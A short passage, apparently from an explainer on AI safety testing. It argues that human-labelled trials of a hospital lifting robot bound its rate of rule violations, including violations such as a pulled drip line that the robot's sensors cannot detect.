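Labels are still valuable for testing, because they don't depend on the inferred constraint. If people watch 299,572 new lifts and reject none, the hospital has its limit on *p*, and the limit covers rules the constraint missed, as long as the labellers notice when one is broken. A nurse would see a drip line come out even if the robot's sensors registered nothing, so the hospital could count those lifts. But the network couldn't distinguish them from other lifts, and the robot couldn't learn to avoid them until someone gave it a sensor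 for the line.
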